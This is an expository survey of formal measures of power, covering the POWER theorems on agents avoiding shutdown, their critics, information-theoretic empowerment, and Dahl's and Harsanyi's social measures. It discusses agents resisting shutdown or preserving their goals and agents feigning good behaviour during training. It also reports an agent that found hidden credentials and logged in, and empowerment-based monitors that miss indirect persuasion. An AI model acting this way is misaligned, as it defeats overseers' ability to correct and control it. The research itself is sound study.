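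A second result compares turning left and turning right at a fork. Suppose the states on the two branches can be reached only through the fork, and the options after turning right contain a relabelled copy of the options after turning left. Then turning right is optimal for at least as many reward functions in every orbit as turning left is. Turning right also tends to seek POWER if the robot cannot get back to the fork after turning left. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent in a room with a vase would tend not to break it immediately, since breaking it only removes options.

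Such exact copies are rare in realistic environments, so Turner and colleagues also study agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. This average depends only on the pattern of states in which the agent ends up. If one set of these patterns contains a relabelled copy of another set, most reward functions make it at least as good to end up in the larger set, provided that the patterns in the two sets share no states with the other patterns worth choosing.

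Such agents therefore tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever. From the junction, the agent can reach four such states: off, the charger and the two spots. With independent uniform rewards, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability at most 1/4. In an environment with a thousand such states, the probability would be at most 1/1,000.

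The robot may still pass through places where it seldom has reason to stay, such as the middle of a room. But it cannot leave the off state, so to end up anywhere else it must never enter that state. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where a player caught by a ghost has one final screen left, while a surviving player has thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

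### When more POWER is a detour

Turner and colleagues show that optimal agents do not seek POWER by definition. If they did, it would be uninformative to show that they seek it. In one example, an agent can go north or north-east. With uniform rewards and in the limit as γ approaches 1, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern state 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, and going north-east with probability 2/3.

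The northern state has more POWER because it offers three final outcomes, while the north-eastern state offers two. But most reward functions favour one of those two, and going north is a detour for an agent that wants either. POWER averages how well agents do, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many, whereas the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how many goals favour it.

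POWER can also count abilities an agent has no realistic way to use. There is a policy under which someone buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, which replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually adopt.

In one example, a state leads to five possible endings, two of which require the agent to find one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 in this sense. One that has learned to reach the three easy endings has 3/4, and one that knows the whole environment has 5/6. So an agent can gain power by learning, even if its surroundings don't change. It may also gain more by heading for two endings it knows how to reach than for three of which it can find only one.

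### Decision-makers that do not optimise

The results on shutdown assume an optimal policy, which real agents rarely have. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace optimality with a weaker property. They define a decision procedure as anything that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and assigns a probability to each outcome. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if a single fixed swap turns every setting that makes the first set more probable than the second into one that makes the second more probable.

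The Pac-Man example has only three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. Suppose the player values death at 10 and the two fruits at 5 and 0. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes survival best. Of the six ways to assign the three values, two favour death and four favour survival. In general, if n different swaps each turn settings that favour the smaller set of outcomes into ones that favour the larger set, and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings in each orbit favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

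Many procedures meet this condition, including one that tries actions, estimates their rewards and then repeats the best one, and one that picks an outcome at random. A procedure that always chooses death does not meet it, because no setting changes what it does. The condition implies little about motivation, since a player that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times out of three and by this standard tends to seek power.

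It also matters whether the settings assign values to actions or to final outcomes. Suppose a player of the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge* has five actions available and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. Four of the five actions lead to death, so if a procedure assigns values to actions, the player dies under most settings. If it assigns values to final outcomes, most settings favour climbing down, because nearly all the outcomes lie beyond the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful.

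Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to ask whether better learning algorithms are more retargetable. DQN, an early deep-learning system, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it leave. Suppose a different algorithm can explore three more rooms and gets a fixed reward for each item it holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and the others contain a sword. If the key is worth more than the sword and the player stays in the first room, swapping the two rewards makes it leave to fetch the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms impress people largely because they can be directed at many different tasks, and that more capable algorithms will therefore have stronger tendencies of this kind.

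### Goals that come from training

Designers choose reward functions to get useful behaviour rather than picking them at random from an orbit, and a trained agent may not have its reward function as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli warn in their own paper that although reward changes a network during training, the network may not pursue reward in new situations. Turner later concluded that focusing on optimal policies for a reward function had been a mistake, but he still thinks the theorems are informative about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan.

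To account for training, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited during training. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end are both compatible with what the agent learned. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

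Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and assume that it can no longer reach any state from its training. Training therefore places no limits on the rewards of the states it can still reach, so swapping those rewards always gives another goal compatible with training.

Suppose a robot can get a reward of 0.9 for shutting down, or 0.05 for each step it spends at a loading bay two steps away. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the bay is worth 9 discounted visits, counted from the next step, for a total of 0.45, so the robot shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 0.05 and the bay is worth 8.1, so the robot keeps going. Swapping rewards has the same effect for any state that the robot can reach and revisit often enough for its discounted visits to total more than one. If there are n such states, the robot does better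 by avoiding shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, leaving ties aside. With nine states, that is at least 90 per cent.

The figure depends on several assumptions, most of which Krakovna and Kramar list. In their model, rewards are never negative and shutdown is rewarded only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model the robot keeps receiving the off state's reward. Krakovna and Kramar's two assumptions together favour staying on. If every step on duty gave the robot a reward of −1 and shutdown gave 0, it would switch off at once.

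The most important assumption is that training selects a goal at random from the compatible set. Under this assumption, a robot that has learned not to run into people in one warehouse would have learned nothing about whether to run into them in the next. CoinRun shows that training can leave a goal ambiguous, but the agent there pursued one of two goals that had always coincided during training, rather than an arbitrary one.

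*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a different reason to expect harmful goals to survive training. It argues that an agent with such goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and that the high reward it earned would reinforce those goals. This argument doesn't require a random draw, but it does assume that the agent already has far-reaching goals and understands that it is in training.

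Turner himself came to doubt several arguments of this kind. In his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he argued that there was no good evidence that future language models would be an existential risk without anyone directing them at a large-scale task. He still worried about people building such models into agents and giving them large projects, misuse by states, competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, and the concentration of power in opaque systems and their owners.

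### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

Thorstad examines how much the theorems contribute to the argument that advanced AI would disempower humanity. Thorstad begins by separating three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- *Goal realisation*: certain means would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means.
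- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but that most defences establish only the first.

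The theorems support the second claim somewhat better than this. In an MDP, the reward function includes everything the agent cares about, so an aversion to robbery would already count against robbing the bank. A result about which actions are optimal therefore describes what an ideal agent would do, given all its scruples. The results about POWER alone are weaker, as the detour example shows. Neither kind of result shows how far the agent would go.

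Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that the desire for power comes in degrees. A state may seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI system could likewise want power, but not enough to seek human extinction.

Thorstad's first objection, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems support the wrong premise. A tendency to avoid shutdown helps explain why people could not easily stop an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it does not show that the agent would try. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they do not yet understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. Thorstad adds that being well placed to achieve one's goals is compatible with wanting to help humanity or save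 the whales.

This objection is sound about catastrophe, but it doesn't remove a smaller problem, which Turner and colleagues used as their example. Designers might plan to deactivate a misbehaving agent, and that plan may fail even if the agent has no larger ambition.

The second objection is that the threat would be easy to remove. Thorstad replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Every state in the network leads to every other. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains relabelled copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem most reward functions favour entering it. In the robot example, if Dreamland had 97 states and there were three other places to stay, a patient robot with independent uniform rewards would enter Dreamland about 97 per cent of the time.

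Anyone who accepts this result must also accept that there is an easy way to make agents harmless. A natural objection is that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep. Thorstad concludes that this objection also removes the support for the original argument about shutdown, because an agent that treats all of Dreamland as one outcome has rewards that do not vary freely from state to state.

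His conclusion is a little too strong. The red and blue buses raise the same difficulty for counting options, and one solution is to count only the differences that could matter to the agent's possible goals. If goals depend on features such as parcels delivered or items held, splitting the off state into a thousand copies adds nothing to the count, while a working robot can still produce many combinations of features that a robot in Dreamland cannot. Shutdown could remain unattractive for most goals of this kind. However, the theorem would then depend on someone's choice of which features matter, as well as on the structure of the environment.

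**Inertness.** Thorstad's third objection is that the arrangements of values produced by swaps have no influence on the agent. Suppose a robot values being off at 3, the charger and ramp at 2, each parking spot at 1 and the junction at 0. It will switch itself off. If the values of being off and of one parking spot were swapped, it would park instead, but the robot acts on the values it has.

The swaps could still matter if they described agents that designers might easily have produced by mistake, but Thorstad doubts that they do. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and thinks it implausible that he could easily have had these values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more arrangements that favour crime, but does not make him any more likely to be a criminal. Much the same would be true of an agent that learns about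 morality from reasonably good training.

Thorstad cites language models' grasp of human values as evidence that such learning is feasible. Stuart Russell had imagined a system that, when asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. The answer shows that the model understood why the plan was wrong. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had the means to carry out a plan, since a system can describe a value correctly without acting on it.

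Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is the most direct formal reply to the inertness objection, because it allows only swaps that training cannot rule out. But it assumes that nothing an agent learns in one state carries over to another, and Thorstad's example of the old lady is about values that do carry over. How often values carry over in trained systems is an empirical question, which the theorems give a reason to investigate. They also show that shutdown is a hard case if learned values generalise badly.

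### Random desires without a vote

Gallow reaches a more mixed conclusion. He draws an agent's desires at random, rather than counting votes within an orbit, and asks which choices would be rational given those desires. How much the agent likes one possible history is independent of how much it likes any other, and every history has the same expected value.

In a one-off decision, any two options are equally likely to be the better one, regardless of resources or safeguards. With three or more options, some can be likelier than others to be best overall. If desires are normally distributed, the agent is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. For example, if one option guarantees one outcome and two others each give even odds of two further outcomes, the guaranteed option is best with probability 0.37 and each gamble with probability 0.32. Averaging two outcomes makes a very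 good or very bad result less likely.

This bias is not obviously a bias towards power. An agent that improves its own intelligence may find it harder to predict what it will do next, and a new and disruptive agent might leave less to chance by ending its existence than by continuing it. The bias is also modest. With n options, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, so with three options each has at least a 25 per cent chance.

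Gallow does find some support for the idea that agents would protect their goals. Suppose that an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change its desires so that it will choose *a*. The agent may care about the change itself, but it is still comparing the one history that follows from changing its desires with the better of the two that could follow from keeping them. If all three histories are equally likely to be best, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the wider claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

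Gallow's closest result to Turner and colleagues' is the bias towards choices that allow more choices later, which made the agent with five prizes likely to wait. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that reconsider at every stage and in agents that commit to a complete plan at the start, though not necessarily to the same degree. Agents that commit to a plan have the bias because more plans include the choice that leaves more decisions open.

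The claim that such an agent would remove people from its path needs further argument. People might threaten its future choices, but they also create choices by constantly confronting it with new decisions. A plan to eliminate humanity would also depend on how humanity responded, which could leave a lot to chance. In a later discussion, Gallow described these as competing biases, because there are more plans that involve seeking power but each is less predictable. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given case.

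A more basic uncertainty is what it means for a choice to serve a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines a probability-based and a fit-based account of "promoting" a goal and finds that neither supports a dangerous form of convergence. Turner and colleagues avoid the question by measuring a goal by its optimal value, which is precise but assumes that a reward function can represent the goal.

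The best remaining reply to Thorstad and Gallow draws on Tarsney's point about absolute power. If a robot can reach any state and stay there, it can attain the best result under its actual reward function, so no swap of reward functions is needed to explain why the position is attractive. But a robot that cares about the people it would have to displace to get there may decide that the harm to them outweighs the benefit, and neither POWER nor the theorems can determine whether it would.

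## Power as information flow from actions to outcomes

Calculating POWER requires choosing a distribution over goals. Empowerment avoids that choice by measuring how much an agent's actions could determine what happens later, regardless of what the agent wants. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005), where they argued that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person.

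Klyubin and colleagues treated the world as a communication channel, in which the agent sends a message by acting and an observer tries to read it from what happens next. Counting the available actions would not capture the agent's power, because several actions can have the same result and the result of a single action can vary.

### Information and capacity

Suppose an observer can see where a parcel ends up but not which command the warehouse robot gave. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which seeing the outcome reduces the observer's uncertainty about the action. It is measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Mutual information depends on how often the robot gives each command, and it is zero if the robot always gives the same one.

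*Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions can produce. The empowerment of a state s over n steps is the capacity of the channel from the agent's next n actions to the state that follows them:

Eₙ(s) = the maximum, over all probability distributions for the n actions, of H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the sequence of actions and S is the final state. H(S) is the uncertainty about the final state for someone who does not know the actions, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does. Uncertainty is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all possibilities, where p is the probability of each. The mutual information is H(S) − H(S | A), and it is the same whether the observer infers actions from outcomes or outcomes from actions.

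A robot has eight commands, each of which sends a parcel to a different bay. If it uses them equally often, H(S) is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and H(S | A) is 0 because the command determines the outcome. The robot's empowerment is therefore 3 bits. A ninth command that sends parcels to one of the same eight bays would not increase its empowerment. In any deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

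Another robot has two commands for two bays, but one parcel in ten goes to the wrong bay. If it gives the commands equally often, the bays are equally likely and H(S) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the command still doesn't know whether it failed, so H(S | A) is 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂(10/9) = 0.47 bits. The robot's empowerment is the difference, about 0.53 bits. If half the parcels went to the wrong bay, its empowerment would be 0. If 90 per cent did, it would be 0.53 bits again, because an observer could infer the opposite command from each outcome.

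Salge, Glackin and Polani's introduction, *Empowerment* (2013), stresses that an agent need not choose its actions according to the distribution that achieves the maximum to have that empowerment. A robot that has never used seven of its eight commands still has 3 bits, so the measure treats power as an ability. It can also describe an ability that an agent wrongly believes it has. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the capacity of the real channel *objective* empowerment and the capacity of the channel as the agent understands it *subjective* empowerment. A robot that doesn't know its access code has expired may have high subjective empowerment but no objective empowerment.

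### Computing it in small worlds and estimating it in large ones

In a small world without chance, empowerment can be calculated by counting the states an agent can reach and taking the base-2 logarithm. Salge and colleagues describe a 10-by-10 maze in which an agent can stay put or move in one of four directions at each step. Over five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined cells, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the most central ones, where it can reach 46.

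When outcomes are uncertain, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate empowerment. It starts by giving every action the same probability, then compares each action's outcomes with the average over all actions. It makes actions with more distinctive outcomes more probable, and repeats until the probabilities settle. Suppose a robot can go left, go right, or spin and go either way at random. In the first round, the outcomes of going left or right each differ from the average by 1 bit and those of spinning by 0, so the algorithm doubles the weight of left and right relative to spinning. The probability of spinning falls from 1/3 to 1/5 and then 1/9, while the estimate of empowerment rises from 0.67 bits to 0.80 and then 0.89, approaching 1 bit.

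Empowerment is hard to compute over long horizons because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps but about 95 trillion of twenty. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which applies empowerment to AI assistants, cites the computation that long horizons require as an obstacle. Salge and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to keep only the sequences that contribute most to empowerment, extend those, and prune again.

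Empowerment can be infinite in a continuous world. A robot arm with perfect control and perfect sensors, for example, could place a parcel at infinitely many distinguishable positions along a shelf. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensor, which limits how many positions an observer can tell apart. It then assumes that small changes in action have proportional effects, and divides a limited amount of effort among the directions in which actions make the most visible difference. The result depends on the amount of noise. On an eight-metre shelf, the arm's empowerment is 3 bits if the observer can distinguish positions a metre apart, and 9.6 bits if the observer can distinguish positions a centimetre apart. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore requires the modeller to specify the resolution, along with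 the time horizon.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates empowerment in large worlds by training an agent in a repertoire of skills. Each skill is a policy that reacts to events as they unfold. A classifier predicts which skill the agent was using from where it started and where it was some time later. The agent is rewarded when the classifier predicts well, so it learns skills with recognisably different results. The more accurate the predictions, the more information the choice of skill carries about the future. This gives a lower bound on empowerment, since a better repertoire might exist. The paper calls the information carried by one particular repertoire *effective* empowerment, and the maximum over all repertoires *potential* empowerment.

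Ji and colleagues then trained a second policy to move to states with high estimated empowerment. In Crafter, a Minecraft-style survival game, the agent unlocked 7 or 8 of the 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explores without external rewards. It gathered materials, made tools, fought off enemies and built shelters. Salge and colleagues had predicted some of this in general terms, noting that an agent with no influence on anything it can perceive is in the same position as a dead one. But Ji and colleagues trained this agent to seek empowerment, so the result does not show that agents with other goals would do the same.

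### The choice of time horizon

Empowerment covers a single moment, n steps ahead, and changing n can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, one robot is parked with two spots to choose from, and the other must go through a passage before it can choose one of three rooms. Over one step, the parked robot has 1 bit of empowerment and the other has 0. Over two or more steps, the parked robot still has 1 bit, but the other has 1.58. POWER changes more gradually with the discount rate because it includes every future step.

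A short horizon misses much of the agent's surroundings. Over one step, an agent in a tiny cell can have as much empowerment as one in an open field, provided it has one free space on every side. A pushable box makes no difference to an agent that cannot reach it in time. A horizon can also be too long. Over 100 steps, the agent in the maze can get from any cell to any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere and gives it no reason to prefer one cell to another. The same happens if the agent's sensors record every action it has taken, because every sequence then counts as a different outcome. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which no place stands out to an all-powerful and all-knowing agent.

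An agent's empowerment also depends on whether it can react to what it observes while acting. For example, a control panel might have two buttons, one for each of two doors, that swap functions at random just before a robot arrives. A display shows which button opens which door. A robot that has to choose its button in advance opens a random door and has no empowerment over the doors, while one that can read the display first has 1 bit. Most early work used plans fixed in advance because they are easier to handle, but Ji and colleagues allow the agent to react.

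### Disagreements with POWER

Turner and colleagues use small examples to argue that POWER captures control over the future better than empowerment does.

In one example, empowerment depends on whether n, the number of steps ahead, is odd or even. Suppose a shuttle starts at a hub and can go to any of eight bays, but must return to the hub after each delivery. After an odd number of steps it could be in any bay, so its empowerment is 3 bits. After an even number it is certainly at the hub, so its empowerment is 0. Empowerment keeps alternating between these values however large n gets. POWER settles on one value as the agent becomes more patient, which is about 0.69 here if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. POWER is the more plausible measure here, since the shuttle's overall control doesn't vanish every other step. Zero is correct only as a measure of what the shuttle can determine at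 that particular moment.

The other example compares two states that have equal empowerment at every horizon. In an adapted version, a robot takes either the north or the south corridor and then stays forever in one of two rooms. In the first building, each corridor leads to its own room. In the second, each corridor leads to both rooms. In either building, the robot has two possible positions after any number of steps, so empowerment is always 1 bit. But the second building has four routes and the first only two. Only in the second can the robot take the north corridor and end up in the room on the south side. With uniform rewards and a discount rate of 0.5, POWER is 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second. This ranking is again correct, unless only the final room matters.

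Both problems come from looking only at the final state. Klyubin and colleagues had already suggested using the whole sequence of sensor readings instead, and Turner and colleagues accept that such a change might deal with their examples. Counting whole routes gives the second building 2 bits and the first 1 bit. The shuttle's total then grows by 3 bits per round trip, so we need to divide it by the number of steps, which gives a steady average of 1.5 bits per step.

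Even with this repair, empowerment and POWER would still disagree in other ways. Going from 512 possible outcomes to 1,024 adds 1 bit of empowerment, as much as going from one to two. With uniform rewards, going from 512 to 1,024 adds less than 0.001 to POWER. But if the agent needs one specific outcome out of 1,024, that last doubling matters a great deal. POWER can reflect this through a different distribution over goals, while empowerment still increases by 1 bit with every doubling.

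Empowerment also falls more than POWER when actions are unreliable. A 10 per cent error rate reduces the two-bay robot's empowerment by almost half. If parcels stay where they land and rewards are uniform, POWER falls only from 0.67 to 0.63, where 0.50 would mean no control at all. For an agent that only wants its parcel in the better bay, being right nine times out of ten keeps much more than half the value of perfect control, so POWER again seems the more accurate measure.

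### Control that nobody could want

Klyubin and colleagues imagined an animal that lives in total darkness. If its eyes detect nothing it can affect, evolution for empowerment would remove them. If the animal can produce a flash that its eyes detect, evolution for empowerment would keep both the eyes and the ability to flash, whether or not flashing is useful.

The most serious objection to empowerment as a measure of power is that it counts control over any distinguishable difference, including differences that nobody could care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and a robot decides which controls respond to the person. Under one setting, the person can flip any one of seven switches at each step, or none, but cannot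 move towards any goal. Over three steps this gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Under the other setting, the switches are frozen, but the person can go to any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or to none of them. This gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. Empowerment is therefore far higher in the setting where every goal is out of reach, and adding switches or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large.

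Their example is contrived, but they also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. The conditions favoured agreement, because every outcome was a possible goal and no control was wasted. Even so, ranking the states by empowerment and by how well a person could attain the goals gave the same order for only about 80% of pairs.

Defenders reply that empowerment is meant to ignore goals. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open and without working out how owning one would change their lives. They value being prepared, and empowerment is meant to measure preparedness. Because it ignores goals, the same formula applies to a bacterium, a robot and a person with a bank account, and it requires only local knowledge of what actions do. A measure that counted only useful control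 would need a list of uses, and would miss any that its author had not thought of. Salge and colleagues accept that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a state its designers want if that state offers few options.

To measure empowerment, a modeller has to decide which differences count as outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues counted only what the agent's own sensors detect, so changing the sensors can completely change the result. In one of Salge and colleagues' examples, an agent that can push a box has higher empowerment near the box if it can see it. If it can't, its empowerment is the same everywhere, although it can move the box just as well. Ji and colleagues chose which variables to count, because an agent can otherwise score highly by disturbing "controllable but meaningless variables". Their simulated four-legged robot went to the middle of the arena when they counted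 all 42 variables describing the robot and a ball, but went to the ball when they counted only the ball's position. In the game Crafter, they counted the agent's inventory but not its health or hunger, since precise control over health would include the ability to damage it.

Much as a list of goals would, these choices determine which differences between outcomes count. The red and blue buses raised the same problem for counting options, and Thorstad's Dreamland raised it for POWER. A robot in Dreamland with 97 ways to count sheep has an empowerment of 6.6 bits if each way is treated as a different outcome, and zero if they are all treated as the same one. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) explicitly reintroduces goals, on the grounds that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining them.

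Empowerment is more informative when it is low. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably attain many different goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment, provided that no outcome satisfies two of the goals at once. If a person usually gets what they pursue, an observer can usually tell from the outcome what they were pursuing, and that information can only have come through their actions. A person who would attain either of two goals nine times out of ten must have at least 0.53 bits of empowerment, the same as the unreliable robot. A person who would certainly attain any of four goals must have at least 2 bits. So someone with 0.1 bits cannot reliably attain whichever of two such goals they choose, but someone with 9 bits may be unable to attain either.

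### Estimates for language-model agents

Empowerment can't be calculated directly for an agent that browses websites or calls software tools, because there are far too many possible texts. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) developed an estimator for such agents, called EELMA, in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They hoped to measure general capability without writing goals or scoring answers.

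EELMA works from text records of what agents observed and did. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers. Two neural networks learn to distinguish the real later observation from decoys taken from other records. One receives only the current observation, while the other also receives the agent's action. The difference between their scores estimates how much the action helps predict later observations. EELMA samples these later observations at random distances into the future, with nearer ones more likely, so a discount rate replaces the fixed horizon.

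EELMA estimates an agent's effective empowerment, which is based on the choices it actually made, not its potential empowerment. The two warehouse robots with identical movement logs would therefore get identical scores, even though one could open the outer gate. An agent that always did the same thing in the same situation would score 0, however skilled it was. Song and colleagues avoid this by giving the agents many different goals, which makes their actions vary.

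The first tests of EELMA used text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which are small enough to calculate effective empowerment directly. The estimates ranked states in nearly the same order as the true values, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement). Agents that reasoned step by step before acting had higher effective empowerment than agents that did not: 0.19 bits compared with 0.01 in the grid world, and 0.29 compared with 0.09 in the puzzle.

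The more realistic tests used WebArena (web-browsing tasks) and τ-bench (customer-service requests that agents handle with software tools). The models tested are now well out of date.

| Test | Models | Relation between empowerment and performance |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit and shop administration | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3, Qwen2.5-32B | rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WebArena: shopping | the same four | none |
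| WebArena, all results pooled | the same four | 0.39 |
| τ-bench: airline | three sizes of Qwen2.5 | same order |
| τ-bench: retail | the same three | reversed |
| τ-bench, all results pooled | the same three | 0.71 |

Each test included only three or four models, so these correlations are weak evidence about agents in general. Still, empowerment correlated better with performance than simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was. The variety of states an agent visited, for example, had a correlation of −0.71 with performance on τ-bench, because the better models made fewer different tool calls.

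Some of the failures illustrate the objection about useless control. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen did badly but had fairly high empowerment, because in 40 per cent of its attempts it left the test site for outside websites, including the real Reddit. It could control where it went, but not anything the task required. In the retail tests, where the models completed only 3 to 7 per cent of tasks, the smaller ones invented many invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. EELMA counted these errors as influence because each one depended on the command. Agents seem to have failed the shopping tasks for another reason, since they could move around the site easily but may have struggled to reason about prices.

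Song and colleagues also tested whether empowerment could reveal that an agent was gaining more access than its operators intended. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and hid the username and password on another page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The average empowerment estimate was 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones, although the estimator was given no information that logging in was important. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which don't give access on their own. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative estimate also shows that the estimator's errors are about as large as the effects it is meant to detect.

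A monitor of this kind could flag when an agent obtains an administrator's password. It would be less likely to detect an agent that persuades the administrator to do the work, because, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, empowerment does not capture indirect influence over what others believe and decide.

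## Power over other agents and over joint decisions

Political scientists began with the indirect influence that empowerment does not measure. *The Concept of Power* (Dahl, 1957) treats power as a relation between people and measures how far one person changes what another does.

### Changing what someone else does

Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. The drivers do so, but nobody would credit him with power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who makes the traffic turn off a main road does have power over the drivers. To capture the difference, Dahl compared two probabilities:

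M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

Here w is something A does, such as making a threat, and x is B's response. M is the amount of A's power over B and ranges from −1 to 1. In Dahl's example, his student Jones has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request makes no difference, so M is 0 for requests. A threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99 per cent, so M is 0.98 for threats.

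M can also be negative. It is −1 if Dahl's son always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay at home and mow the lawn, but would otherwise have stayed. Riker (1964) points out in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* that this is still a way to influence someone. A father who expects the reaction can ask for the opposite of what he wants.

The measure works well for a threat that A makes but never carries out. Jones nearly always reads the book, so Dahl hardly ever has to fail him, but M is still 0.98 because w stands for making the threat. The measure works less well when A never even makes the threat. Suppose every student knows that Dahl fails people who don't read the book. Jones then reads it whether or not Dahl mentions it, so the two probabilities are equal and M is 0. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objects that Dahl's conditions exclude this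 kind of influence, which works through the reactions that people anticipate. Abizadeh's mafia godfather, whose henchmen act before he states his wishes, is a similar case.

Dahl required A to act first because the order of events shows who is really in charge. In his example, officials comply with every new policy their company president announces, although each policy came from the head of the sales department. But the same requirement leaves out power that works by anticipation, where the person who obeys acts first.

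M is also 0 if B wants the outcome anyway. If Jones loves economic history and would read the book with probability 0.99, the threat changes nothing. M correctly describes the threat's effect here, but Dahl still has power over Jones's reading. He could threaten to fail Jones for reading the book, and Jones would then probably not read it. To find this power, an observer has to calculate M for both responses, including the one A does not want.

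Even when every M is known, it may be impossible to rank two people by power. In Dahl's example, he can get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave town, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl saw no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale, so he thought any answer about whether he or the police had more power would be arbitrary.

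### What it costs to use power and to resist it

In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, Harsanyi (1962) argued that Dahl's measure omits two costs. The *costs* of A's power over B are what A gives up to acquire or use it. The *strength* of A's power is what B would lose by refusing to comply.

Suppose a driver would give up £100 to avoid working on Saturday. One manager can withhold a £110 bonus if he refuses, and another can dismiss him, which would cost him £5,000. Either threat gets him to work, so M is 1 for both managers. But if the driver would give up £1,000 to attend a wedding that day, only the second threat works. Strength therefore indicates how much B's wishes could change before A lost power over B.

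The costs to the managers differ too. Dismissing the driver might cost £3,000 in recruitment, but the manager who threatens it pays only if the threat fails. A third manager, who offers £110 for each Saturday worked, pays whenever the offer succeeds. All three managers can change the driver's behaviour to the same extent, but the third can't afford to do it as often.

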